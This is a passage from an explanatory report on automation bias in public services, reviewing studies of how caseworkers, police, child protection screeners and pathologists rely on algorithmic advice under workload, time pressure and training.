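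Deliberate measures might have a similar effect without a scandal. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a follow-up that repeats the earlier design but makes a random subset of participants accountable for their decision before they take it.

### What police officers trusted

Unlike a stereotype, professional experience can be a good reason to accept advice. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested how Dutch police officers responded to advice that fitted or contradicted their professional experience. The 124 officers read up to three short scenarios, about a burglary, a robbery at a cash machine and a stabbing. In each one, they chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended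 one of the two.

The researchers interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place would seem right to them. Officers said, for example, that people who rob cash machines nearly always escape by motorway, so a spot near the motorway fitted their judgement and a spot further away did not. The system recommended one or the other at random. About half the time, it added a one-sentence explanation, for example that robbers often flee by motorway. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

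| | Average trust, no explanation | Average trust, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice fitted officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice more when it matched their expectations. The explanations made no significant difference, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect when advice went against officers' judgement. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about software that predicts where crime will occur. It tested several forms of explanation on 12 police experts and 180 lay participants. None helped them judge when to trust the system, and they often relied on their existing beliefs.

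Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow advice that confirms their judgement, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about trust. They show that officers trusted matching advice more and were more likely to follow advice they trusted, though this second link was weak. Under their simpler statistical model, officers would follow advice about 52 per cent of the time when they rated their trust in it at 4, and about 63 per cent when they rated it at 6. Conflicting advice lowered trust by only about 0.4 of a point, so the loss of trust alone would make officers about 2 percentage points less likely to follow it. Officers may also have rejected conflicting advice because they preferred the other place, but Selten and colleagues do not compare how often officers followed matching and conflicting advice.

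The experiment also had no right answer, since the suspects were imaginary and could have fled either way. It therefore shows what officers compare the advice with, but not whether they catch errors. Officers who check advice against their own judgement would catch a faulty recommendation that contradicts their experience, but would miss an error they share with the software. They would also distrust a tool that was right about something most officers get wrong. Selten and colleagues make this last point about tools that developers have carefully corrected for bias, whose advice may look wrong to the officers who most need it.

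### When a benefits chatbot is wrong

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, put 45 questions with known answers to 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people claim SNAP (formerly food stamps) and other American benefits, but do not decide claims.

The multiple-choice questions covered California's food stamp rules and drew on mistakes that government quality checks had found in real cases. One was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The rules allow it for an older or disabled person, but not for a younger adult without a disability. Two experts confirmed each answer.

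A control group of 31 caseworkers answered the questions without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers prepared the 45 suggestions in advance and made between none and 21 of them wrong, which set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53 and 100 per cent.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Their average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
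| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

Even the worst chatbots helped on average. The questions were hard, and a caseworker who guessed every time would have got 20 to 25 per cent right.

But wrong suggestions did harm that the averages don't show. For 35 questions, Gosciak and colleagues could compare caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion with others who saw a correct one or none. They classed each question as easy, medium or hard by how well the control group did on it. The last column below is an extra calculation from their figures. It gives the accuracy a chatbot needs on that type of question to do more good than harm.

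| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

Gosciak and colleagues found that on easy questions, a wrong suggestion from a chatbot cut caseworkers' accuracy from 75 to 29.7 per cent. Many caseworkers who would have answered correctly on their own must have deferred to the chatbot, or stopped thinking once they had read its answer.

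The formula behind the last column is

accuracy needed = harm from a wrong suggestion ÷ (benefit from a correct one + harm from a wrong one)

On easy questions, a correct suggestion adds only about 10 points, because most caseworkers already know the answer, while a wrong one subtracts about 45. The chatbot must therefore give more than four correct suggestions for every wrong one to avoid doing net harm on these questions. On hard questions, a correct suggestion helps more than a wrong one hurts, because caseworkers who are guessing would often be wrong anyway.

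Nava, a company that worked with the researchers, had built a real chatbot for caseworkers like these, and it answered 85 per cent of the study's questions correctly. If it was no more accurate on easy questions than on the rest, it would raise caseworkers' accuracy on easy questions by only about 2 points. An agency that looked only at the overall figure would miss how little the tool helped staff with rules they already knew.

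The figures for easy questions are less reliable than the rest because only four of the 35 questions were easy. The sorting method also exaggerates the contrast. Some questions will have counted as easy because the control group happened to do well on them, and another group would probably have scored a little lower even without a chatbot. This can't explain a 45-point fall, especially as caseworkers who saw correct suggestions on the same questions scored higher than the control group.

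Gosciak and colleagues also chose the most plausible wrong suggestion they had for each question, so caseworkers might catch less plausible errors more often. The experiment may understate the harm on hard questions, because the researchers asked participants not to use search engines or other outside help, which left them guessing when they didn't know a rule. At work they could look it up or ask a colleague, but a confident wrong answer might stop them.

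### Good advice that caseworkers rejected

The best chatbots made at most two errors in 45 questions, yet the caseworkers who used them got about 11 wrong on average. Wrong suggestions can explain at most two of those errors. In the others, the chatbot gave the correct answer and the caseworker chose a different one. Even when the chatbot was right every time, caseworkers answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly.

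Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80 per cent of the time. Beyond that point, their accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". They attribute the gap to a lack of trust and to caseworkers' difficulty in judging the suggestions, but they did not test what would close it.

The evidence for the second explanation is strong. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (the correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). They reported following about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and they did not agree significantly more or less often with good chatbots than with bad ones, or at the end of the test than at the start. Those who had agreed with the chatbot more often before were more likely to agree with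 it again. Whether caseworkers followed a suggestion seems to have depended more on their general willingness to agree than on the suggestion itself.

The caseworkers who thought most highly of their chatbot scored better than the others, even though their opinions were unrelated to its quality. Even the worst chatbot was about as accurate as an unaided caseworker, so following the chatbot more often usually improved a caseworker's score, whatever the reason for following it.

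Telling staff to trust such a tool more would therefore lead them to accept more of the correct suggestions they now reject, but also more of the wrong ones. With a chatbot that is nearly always right, the benefit would outweigh the harm, so Gosciak and colleagues regard unused good advice as the larger problem as chatbots improve. But however accurate the chatbot is on average, a rare wrong answer could still lead to an applicant losing a food allowance, and caseworkers who had learned to agree with the chatbot would be less likely to prevent this.

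Research outside benefits offices has found the same combination of errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of laws and policies that rely on human checks, concluded that people discount accurate predictions and rely on inaccurate ones because they struggle to tell them apart. In one of its examples, London police officers who were supposed to check the matches suggested by a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were.

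### Would the people who decide claims do better?

Government officials who decide food stamp claims have more training in the programme than Gosciak's caseworkers, who must cover many programmes at once. Only 4 per cent of the caseworkers said they were very familiar with the material, and on average they thought about half the questions reflected their daily work. Officials would presumably find more of the questions easy. That might give them the confidence to reject a wrong suggestion, but among the caseworkers, wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions.

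*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with officials who decide unemployment benefit claims in Colorado. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, these officials write to both with further questions. The researchers built a tool that suggested topics to ask about and then drafted the questions, which officials could edit, delete or add to. In the trial, officials worked on real past cases, some with the tool and some without it.

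Officials rated the tool highly, but it saved them no time. The questions they wrote with it were much better than those in the agency's old records, but no better than those unaided colleagues wrote during the trial. The unaided officials presumably also improved on the old records, so some feature of the trial, such as fewer distractions, may explain much of the apparent gain. Magesh and colleagues did not test whether officials caught planted errors. Like the Los Angeles caseworkers' opinions, though, the officials' ratings show that approval of a tool is weak evidence that it helps the people using it.

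Professional knowledge may still offer some protection against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies that did not find the bias, specialists worked on tasks that resembled their own jobs. The survey suggests that many participants in the nine studies had no reason to check the advice properly.

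A military comparison had a similar result. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the general public made an identification, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. The cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9 per cent of cases, and the public in 9.0 per cent. The cadets may have differed from the public in many ways besides their training. Like the chatbot experiment, this one tested only errors of commission, so neither can show whether an official reading a summary would notice that a page was missing.

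The Los Angeles results suggest that professional status alone is not a reliable safeguard. The participants were caseworkers with an average of four years in the job, and the questions concerned a benefit they helped people to claim. Their scores were only weakly related to their years of experience. About 37 per cent failed a question checking whether they were reading carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept these participants' answers in the main analysis because they considered divided attention normal in this work, and excluding those answers gave similar results.

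Attention also depends on how much effort it takes to act on a doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions, some of which were wrong. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI favourably. Some may have looked less closely because finding an error would mean more work. Others may have noticed the error and left it, as some Polish clerks did with profiles they knew to be wrong.

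## What does a heavy workload do to the way officials use the tool?

Suppose a benefits caseworker has a working day of 420 minutes to decide 60 files, each with a recommendation from an automated tool. Checking a recommendation fully against the documents takes 20 minutes, so she can check 21 files, or 35 per cent, and only if she spends no time on the other 39. If she had 30 files instead, she could check 70 per cent of them.

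Suppose an official has time to fully check only a fixed number of files, which she picks at random. Suppose also that the tool is wrong in one file in ten and that a full check always finds the mistake. If she is given fewer files, the number of errors she misses falls by a larger percentage than the number of files.

| | 60 files | 30 files |
|---|---|---|
| Files she can check | 21 | 21 |
| Share of files checked | 35% | 70% |
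| Tool's errors | 6 | 3 |
| Errors she catches, on average | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Errors that get through | 3.9 | 0.9 |

Halving the number of files removes more than three-quarters of the errors that get through, even though the caseworker is equally skilled and sceptical in both columns. If an agency finds more over-reliance in its busy offices, it can't conclude that the staff there are more prone to automation bias, because they may just not have enough time to check every file.

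The share she can check is

share checked = minutes available ÷ (files × minutes per check)

up to a maximum of 1. Real caseworkers have other options, such as giving each of the 60 files seven minutes. That might be enough to notice a wrong date of birth but not a missing page. She could also check only the recommendations that look doubtful, which works if the wrong ones look doubtful. Gosciak's Los Angeles caseworkers, who could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one, give little reason to count on that.

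"Workload" covers several conditions that affect decisions in different ways. Time pressure, a limit on the minutes available for one decision, can stop an official from noticing that the tool is wrong. Caseload is the number of open cases that a worker or an agency carries. Downstream capacity is the resources available at later stages, such as free investigators or places on a training programme. A hotline worker with plenty of time may accept the tool's rating of a child as high risk but still close the call because nobody is free to visit. Most experiments have tested time pressure, while the best field records concern caseload and capacity.

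### Experiments against the clock

In the experiment most like a queue of cases, participants recommended jokes to simulated customers who arrived one after another and waited in line (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026, *Algorithm Reliance*). The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports roughly 400 participants. For each customer, participants saw how that person had rated four jokes, then chose one of eight others to recommend. They could select the algorithm's choice with one click. They earned more if the customer liked the joke and had not waited long.

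Snyder and colleagues told their high-load group that customers would arrive every eight seconds on average, in five rounds of five minutes. A participant who spent 12 seconds on each customer could serve only 25 of the 37 or 38 who arrived in a round.

A high workload and a better algorithm each made participants more willing to use the algorithm's advice. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better one gave better recommendations and those with the worse one gave slightly worse recommendations. Relying on a tool under pressure can therefore be sensible, but it becomes a problem when the tool is poor, and officials in a hurry have less time to check.

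*Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reported that participants generally relied very little on the algorithm and that the effect of load grew over time. It attributed this growth to experience, since a faster stream of customers gave people more chances to use the algorithm and more feedback on how it did. The screen showed participants what they had earned from each customer right after they served them. Caseworkers rarely get comparable feedback. A hotline worker who takes twice as many calls does not learn twice as much about which children later came to harm, particularly for the calls she closed. Some of the increase in reliance in the joke experiment may have come from people learning that the algorithm worked, and a busy public office would not reproduce that part.

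Medical evidence comes closer to professional work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts first did this alone. After a two-week break they did it again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice:

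reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The scale again runs from 0, for ignoring the advice, to 1, for adopting it. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. At these averages, an expert who first said 20 per cent and then saw an estimate of 40 would settle on 29.6 without the countdown and 30.8 with it.

The experts gave up a correct first judgement for wrong advice equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 decisions each. Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true value, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In those 19 cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but with so few cases and a wide spread within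 each group, the difference could well be chance.

It is also unclear how much of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 came from the advice. The formula ignores direction, so it counts any change between the two rounds as reliance, even a change away from the tool's estimate. People who rush probably give less consistent estimates, which alone would raise the figure. In a regression that accounted for direction, the advice also had more weight under the countdown, 0.48 compared with 0.41. But a hurried first estimate reflects the expert's view less accurately, which would also shift some of the weight to the advice.

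The AI system reduced the experts' average error both with and without the countdown. When they worked alone, the countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. When they used the system, it increased from 11.7 to 12.2, but the study was too small to establish that the system reduced the countdown's effect. Rosbach and colleagues add that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases, not from a timer on each one. A pathologist with many cases can spend longer on a difficult image and less time on an easy one, which their experiment did not allow.

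Haduong and Smith (2024) found a different kind of harm in a larger experiment with members of the public. For *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, they recruited 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person gave an answer, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final choice. The researchers selected the reviews so that the AI was wrong half the time. Under time pressure, participants earned a 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

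Under the time limit, participants who saw a written explanation of the AI's answer corrected fewer of their own mistakes and gave up more of their correct answers, so relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both fell significantly. For participants who saw no explanation, the limit made little difference to how often they took correct advice, but they stuck to their own correct answers less often. If the time limit had simply made people defer to the AI, they would have accepted more correct advice as well as more wrong advice, and relative AI reliance would have risen.

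Haduong and Smith attribute the decline to rushing. Participants took about 20 of their allotted 30 seconds per review when the timer was running, and about 30 seconds when it was not. One person admitted to relying on the AI's decision in the timed cases and looking for typing errors in the rest. The result is of limited use to an agency because people can hardly do the task. Human accuracy is about 55 per cent, so participants had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's advice.

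Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that the AI's accuracy matters most. Accurate AI partly offset the harm from time pressure, while faulty AI made people less accurate whether or not they were in a hurry. Among the earlier experiments that Rosbach and colleagues review, some found that people depended more on automation under time limits, and others found that they depended on it less.

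Together, the experiments provide moderate evidence that people use a tool's advice more when they are short of time. The evidence that they also accept more of its errors is weaker, and whether they do depends on the tool, the task and the person's own knowledge. None of these experiments involved officials deciding cases.

### When the agency is full

Hotline records show how staff respond to a shortage at a later stage of the process. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Load on Child Welfare Screening*, studied a county's child protection hotline. They don't name the county, but two of the five authors worked for Allegheny County, so this is almost certainly the hotline whose staff screened in many of the calls that a software fault had scored too low. A later draft, *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System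 Workload*, gives a fuller analysis of 40,647 referrals from January 2017 to November 2022. It focuses on calls that staff were free to close without an investigation.

Caseload in this study means the number of open cases across the whole agency. Hotline staff don't carry those cases themselves, so a high caseload is a sign to them that colleagues elsewhere are stretched, but a poor measure of how much time they have for each call.

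The most solid finding is that staff sent fewer calls for investigation when the agency had more open cases. On average, they sent 48 per cent of calls. The coefficient in the later draft implies that 100 more open cases would lower that share to about 41 per cent.

The researchers then asked whether the rate at which staff departed from the score varied with caseload. They counted a departure when staff closed a call with a score of 15 or more, or screened in a call with a score below 15. By this count, 36 per cent of decisions were departures. The researchers chose this cut-off themselves. The county told staff to investigate only when the score was above 17 and the call involved a child of 16 or under. It encouraged them to close a call only when the score was 11 or lower and no child was under 12. The researchers therefore counted closing a call with a score of 16 as a departure, even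 though it went against no county instruction.

According to the researchers, staff departed from the tool's recommendations more often when caseloads were low or high than when they were moderate. In quiet periods they admitted more low-risk calls, and when the agency was full they closed more high-risk ones. An invented example with 100 calls, half of them scoring 15 or more, shows how this could happen even if nobody changed their opinion of the tool.

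| Open cases in the agency | High-score calls investigated (of 50) | Low-score calls investigated (of 50) | Departures from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 40 | 22 | 10 + 22 = 32 |
| Average | 34 | 12 | 16 + 12 = 28 |
| Many | 24 | 6 | 26 + 6 = 32 |

The staff in this example could be ranking the calls in the same order every time. They can carry out 62 investigations when the agency is quiet and 30 when it is full, and they stop when they reach that limit. A manager who saw departures from the tool rise from 28 to 32 might think that staff trusted it less, when only the number of investigators had changed.

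### Is the U-shape real?

The evidence for a U is weaker than the draft suggests. The regression models the chance of a departure with two terms for caseload, so that the log-odds change by

−0.128L + 0.0003L²

where L is the number of open cases divided by 10. A curve of this form reaches its lowest point at L = 0.128 ÷ (2 × 0.0003), which is about 213, or 2,133 open cases. The highest caseload in the data was 2,129. If the printed coefficients were exact, departures would have fallen all the way from the quietest day to the busiest, and the right-hand side of the U would lie outside the data.

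But the coefficients are rounded, and any value between 0.00025 and 0.00035 would be printed as 0.0003. Depending on the unrounded values, the turning point could be anywhere between about 1,820 and 2,570 open cases. The next table is an extra calculation of how the departure rate at the lowest and highest caseloads varies across this range, assuming a rate of 36 per cent at the average caseload of 1,898.

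| Coefficients | Turning point | 1,637 open cases | 1,898 open cases | 2,129 open cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 2,133 | 50% | 36% | 32% |
| Lowest turning point that rounding allows | 1,820 | 38% | 36% | 43% |
| Highest turning point that rounding allows | 2,570 | 62% | 36% | 23% |

Only the middle row shows a U-shaped pattern. In the bottom row, staff depart from the score much less when the agency is full, which is the opposite of the claim for busy periods. The published figures are compatible with every row. They do support the narrower claim that departures were more common at low caseloads than at average ones, although the size of that difference is very uncertain. The draft's summary table adds to the doubt because it gives a median caseload lower than the minimum, so at least some of its entries are misplaced.

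The January 2024 version did find a U-shaped relationship with a turning point inside the data, but for a different measure, the number of calls per screener each day. Tang and colleagues' coefficients put the turning point at about 2.4 calls, and the data ran from 1 to 5.5. Calls per screener is a closer measure of time pressure than the agency's caseload. The later draft no longer reports this result. It controls separately for the day's total calls and the number of screeners, and finds no clear effect of either on departures. It has no squared term for daily calls, so it could not have detected a U-shaped effect.

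Other differences between the drafts make it hard to say which is right. The earlier one used 64,870 referrals and did not count decisions on middling scores as departures. Both also describe associations. Every call on a given day has the same caseload figure, so the 40,647 referrals provide far fewer separate measurements of caseload. Those measurements also change slowly over the six years, alongside other changes in the county. The researchers controlled for year, month and holidays, but acknowledged that a publicity campaign, for example, could bring in more calls that were also less serious.

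Tang and colleagues regard the staff's behaviour as a strength because people can consider how busy the agency is, which the tool does not account for. Their evidence for a benefit is that investigations take longer when more are open. The effect was small in their analysis of individual investigations. Doubling the number of open investigations was associated with investigations lasting about 6 per cent longer, and the result was only marginally significant.

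That has to be weighed against the harm of closing high-risk calls. The later draft reports an overall false negative rate of 2.28 per cent, where a false negative is a closed call followed by a child's removal from home within 90 days. It doesn't report whether the rate rose when the agency was full, so readers can't tell whether staff closed the right calls. Two children with the same score and the same allegation had different chances of a visit depending on how many other families the county was dealing with. This is rationing, which an agency may be unable to avoid, but a record of overrides makes it look like a series of judgements about individual children.

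### Does pressure make officials defer?

*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper by Wu, gives the opposite account, in which busy officials stop thinking and follow the tool. Wu used national records of American child protection cases from 2010 to 2023 to compare counties that adopted predictive screening tools with counties that did not, before and after adoption. Counties with a tool carried out no more investigations than before. But the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment (the substantiation rate) fell by about 15 per cent, and the average investigation took 7.36 days longer, an increase of about 14 per cent.

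Wu's explanation is that staff under time pressure default to the tool's recommendation. Their work shifts from analysing cases to checking outputs and handling exceptions, so investigators visit more of the wrong families. The time pressure is an inference, because the outcome measures are the number of investigations and the substantiation rate, neither of which measures how much time screeners had or how often they followed the tool.

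The fall was confined to reports from professionals, such as teachers and doctors, which suggests that the tools did influence decisions. Professionals' reports tend to lead to confirmed cases more often than reports from relatives or neighbours. Some screening tools, like Douglas County's, take no account of what the new report alleges. If staff gave more weight to such a score and less to the report, their decisions would suffer most where the reports were most informative. But staff with plenty of time could also do this, because they believed in the score or because managers expected them to use it.

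The substantiation rate is also an imperfect measure of good screening. Some of these tools predict whether a child will later be placed outside the home, not whether an investigator can confirm the current allegation. A county that used a tool to find children at long-term risk might confirm fewer allegations and still protect more children.

*Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial, suggests that this can happen. When child protection workers were randomly given access to an algorithm, child injuries fell by 29 per cent. The workers examined the other information about each case more carefully, and they directed investigations to children at greater risk of harm, whatever the algorithm had predicted for them. This is nearly the opposite of routinised deference. The trial covers one setting and Wu's data cover many, so the two findings could both be correct, but giving a screening team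 a tool clearly does not automatically lead to deference.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares teams working with and without a score in the same office. Screening teams in a county in the western United States met for one-hour sessions in the morning or the afternoon. Because of a technical limitation in the case management system, the score could appear only in the morning. The study uses about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one person in one referral.

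Teams with the score screened in fewer low-risk referrals, and they put more of the cases they accepted on a less intrusive track. The score had no such effect on higher-risk referrals, and its influence faded over time. If teams responded to a tight schedule mainly by letting the tool decide, its influence should have been stronger and should have grown as using it became routine. But Haim and Vaithianathan did not compare busy weeks with quiet ones, so their study can't show whether the score mattered more when the teams were busier.

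### VioGén and the cost of raising a score

Spanish police use VioGén, an Interior Ministry system, to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. The software assigns a risk level, which the officer can raise. In an external audit published in 2022, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers keep the automatic level in 95 per cent of cases. It also claimed that they raise the level less often when they are overworked.

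The acceptance rate can't support that remark, because it is a single figure for all officers. Supporting it would require comparing the same police stations in busy and quiet periods, or similar stations with different numbers of open cases. The remark is plausible and may reflect what people in the system told the auditors, but it isn't a measured finding.

If the effect exists, it could have more than one cause. An officer with ten minutes may not ask the extra question that would show the software had underestimated the danger. An officer who does see the danger may still leave the risk level alone, because raising it would oblige an already stretched unit to provide more protection. In that case the shortage comes at a later stage, as it did on the American hotline. Giving officers more time for each interview would help only with the first problem. Either way, an officer who fails to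 raise a level that is too low leaves the woman with less protection than she needs.

### Where the saved minutes go

The time a tool saves could in principle be enough for officials to check its output. Whether it is depends on how the agency uses that time, and on whether the tool saves it by removing the step that a check would require.

The British asylum system illustrates the second difficulty. In its 2025 evaluation of a pilot, the Home Office found that software that summarised asylum interviews saved 23 minutes per case. It also found that 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and excluded them from the pilot. Caseworkers save time by not reading the whole transcript, but, as with the Disclosure and Barring Service's summaries, they can find an omission only by going back to it.

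An agency cannot keep most of the time that summaries save and also have caseworkers check most of them against the full transcript. Suppose a transcript takes 40 minutes to read and the summary saves 23 minutes. A caseworker who reads the full transcript in half her cases spends an average of 20 minutes per case on checking, so she saves only 3 minutes. If she reads it in six cases out of ten, checking takes an average of 24 minutes per case, which is more than the summary saves.

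Nevada's employment department hired Google to build a tool that reads transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and drafts a ruling for a human referee to review. When Gizmodo reported on the plan in 2024, a legal aid worker in the state warned that the tool would save as much time as officials hoped only if the review was very cursory. The tool was not yet in use, but the reasoning is hard to fault, because a referee who listens to the evidence, weighs it and compares her conclusion with the draft has done nearly all the work of writing the ruling.

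In the Colorado trial, the tool that drafted questions for unemployment claims saved officials no time overall, so it freed none for extra checking. Officials may have saved time on writing but spent it reading and editing the drafts.

*Algorithm Reliance* reports that participants in the joke experiment worked faster than people without an algorithm only when the load was high and the algorithm was good. They were especially quick in the later rounds, as they increasingly defaulted to its advice. In the other groups, people who used the algorithm still spent time deciding whether to use it. The faster participants saved time by skipping the deliberation that human oversight is supposed to provide. That was the right choice in this experiment because the algorithm was good and little was at stake.

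When a tool does free some time, a manager with a backlog has an obvious reason to assign more files. Suppose the caseworker at the start of this section has 30 files a day and checks 70 per cent of them. New software takes over the routine work on each file, so her manager raises her target to 60. If she still has only 420 minutes for checking, her coverage falls to 35 per cent. Each decision now costs the agency less, but more of the tool's errors reach the public. To prevent this, an agency has to reserve time for checking before it sets the target, which is one argument for limits on caseloads.

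More time is not enough by itself, either. Haduong and Smith also tested a version in which participants lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. These participants spent 40 per cent longer on their first decision and 10 per cent longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. They knew little about the subject and had nothing to look up, so the extra time gave them no new information. A caseworker who can check documents and make phone calls could make better use of an extra ten minutes, provided she can recognise a wrong recommendation.

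## Does training make officials better at catching errors?

Training can get people to check a tool's output more often, and practice on faulty output can help them notice the kind of fault they practised on. Short lessons about AI in general have been less effective, and one led people to reject more good advice without clearly catching more bad advice. Nearly all the experiments used pupils, students, doctors or members of the public. The evidence on public servants comes mostly from interviews, in which staff often describe very little training.

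### Learning by guesswork

Most of the 13 call screeners and supervisors interviewed at Allegheny County's child protection hotline knew very little about how their risk score worked, though they had used it for years. Several remembered a basic lesson, years earlier, on how to run and view the score. Few recalled anyone telling them which facts about a family the model used or how much each one counted. The county had published documents about the model on its website but deliberately told staff little, because the tool's designers and managers feared that screeners who understood the model would choose what to enter to get the score they wanted.

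Staff experimented instead. They bet on what a family's score would be, and they ran the score with a relative left off the report, then added the relative and compared the results. This taught them, for example, that repeated reports pushed a score up, which helped them discount a high score when two separated parents kept reporting each other.

But some of the staff's theories were wrong. Staff believed that a report with more people in it got a higher score, but in the model, having more children lowered the score. One screener said that the allegations had no effect, then added two new ones to a case and saw the score go up. These mistakes matter because staff used their theories to judge whether a family's score was too high. A screener who discounts a high score because the family has six children is correcting for an effect that the model doesn't have. After three hours of training,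 the caseworkers in Douglas County who blamed high scores on criminal records made the same kind of mistake, because their tool did not use those records.

Staff elsewhere have had to use tools with as little preparation. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a two-year study at a child welfare agency. The law required caseworkers there to use algorithms to assess children's mental health needs, choose foster carers and set the carers' pay, although they had no statistical training. *Decision-supporting algorithms in the public sector* (Næsborg-Andersen, Hammerslev and Ullits, 2023) examines Danish caseworkers' experience with a tool that assessed the risks facing newly unemployed people. Caseworkers have to be able to explain their decisions, but tools of this kind give a result without the reasoning. A caseworker who doesn't know what a rating is based on will find it hard to defend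 or dispute.

### What agencies teach

*Building an AI‑ready public workforce*, a policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, describes examples of the AI training governments offer. Basic training is often a short online course, such as the French health insurance fund's self-paced, one-hour module on generative AI. A few programmes are much longer. Austrian civil servants, for example, can earn a certificate by completing eight days of training on AI, digital or data topics within three years. According to the brief, courses with a trainer work better than self-paced ones, and training should fit the person's job, but most public institutions have no structured way of identifying the AI skills their staff need. The brief also mentions a duty under EU law to ensure that staff have enough "AI literacy".

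These examples show which courses are available, but not how many caseworkers took them or whether those who did caught more errors. Staff are using the software anyway. In a September 2024 survey cited by the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, more than half of senior government workers said they regularly used AI.

"AI training" can also mean very different things. For a tool that summarises case files, like the one at the Disclosure and Barring Service, it could cover any of the following:

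| Training in | What a caseworker might learn |
|---|---|
| Operating the software | How to open the summary and follow a citation to its source |
| General AI literacy | That language models sometimes invent facts or leave them out |
| This tool's known errors | That this tool often skips scanned handwritten letters |
| Finding errors, with feedback | How to spot an omission, by checking practice files and then seeing what she missed |

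The Allegheny screeners remembered training only in operating the software, and the French module covers general AI literacy. Both kinds of training are easy to provide because an agency can teach them without knowing how well its own tool performs. An agency has to measure its tool's errors before it can teach staff about them, and practice sessions require case files with reliable correct answers, including some where the tool's output is wrong.

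### More sceptical or more skilled?

Training can make caseworkers more willing to reject a tool's advice or better at recognizing when it is wrong, and these two effects are easy to confuse. In the following hypothetical example, a tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 10 of which are wrong.

| The caseworker | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 10) | Right recommendations rejected (of 90) | Errors at the end | Skill (d′) |
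|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 9 | 15 | 1.0 |
| More sceptical | 6 | 20 | 24 | 1.0 |
| More skilled | 7 | 4 | 7 | 2.2 |

The last column is a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate these two changes:

d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations rejected) − z(share of right recommendations rejected)

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A caseworker who rejects right and wrong recommendations at the same rate has a d′ of 0.

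When the caseworker becomes more sceptical, she catches two more of the tool's errors but makes 11 new errors herself. The course would seem successful if the trainer counted only the errors she caught.

### Four minutes on how ChatGPT works

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, found that a short training text did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong answers among 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. The pupils solved eight maths puzzles, each accompanied by an answer from ChatGPT, and half of the answers were wrong. Beforehand, 19 of them spent about four minutes reading the training text, which covered how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it sensibly. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

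| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

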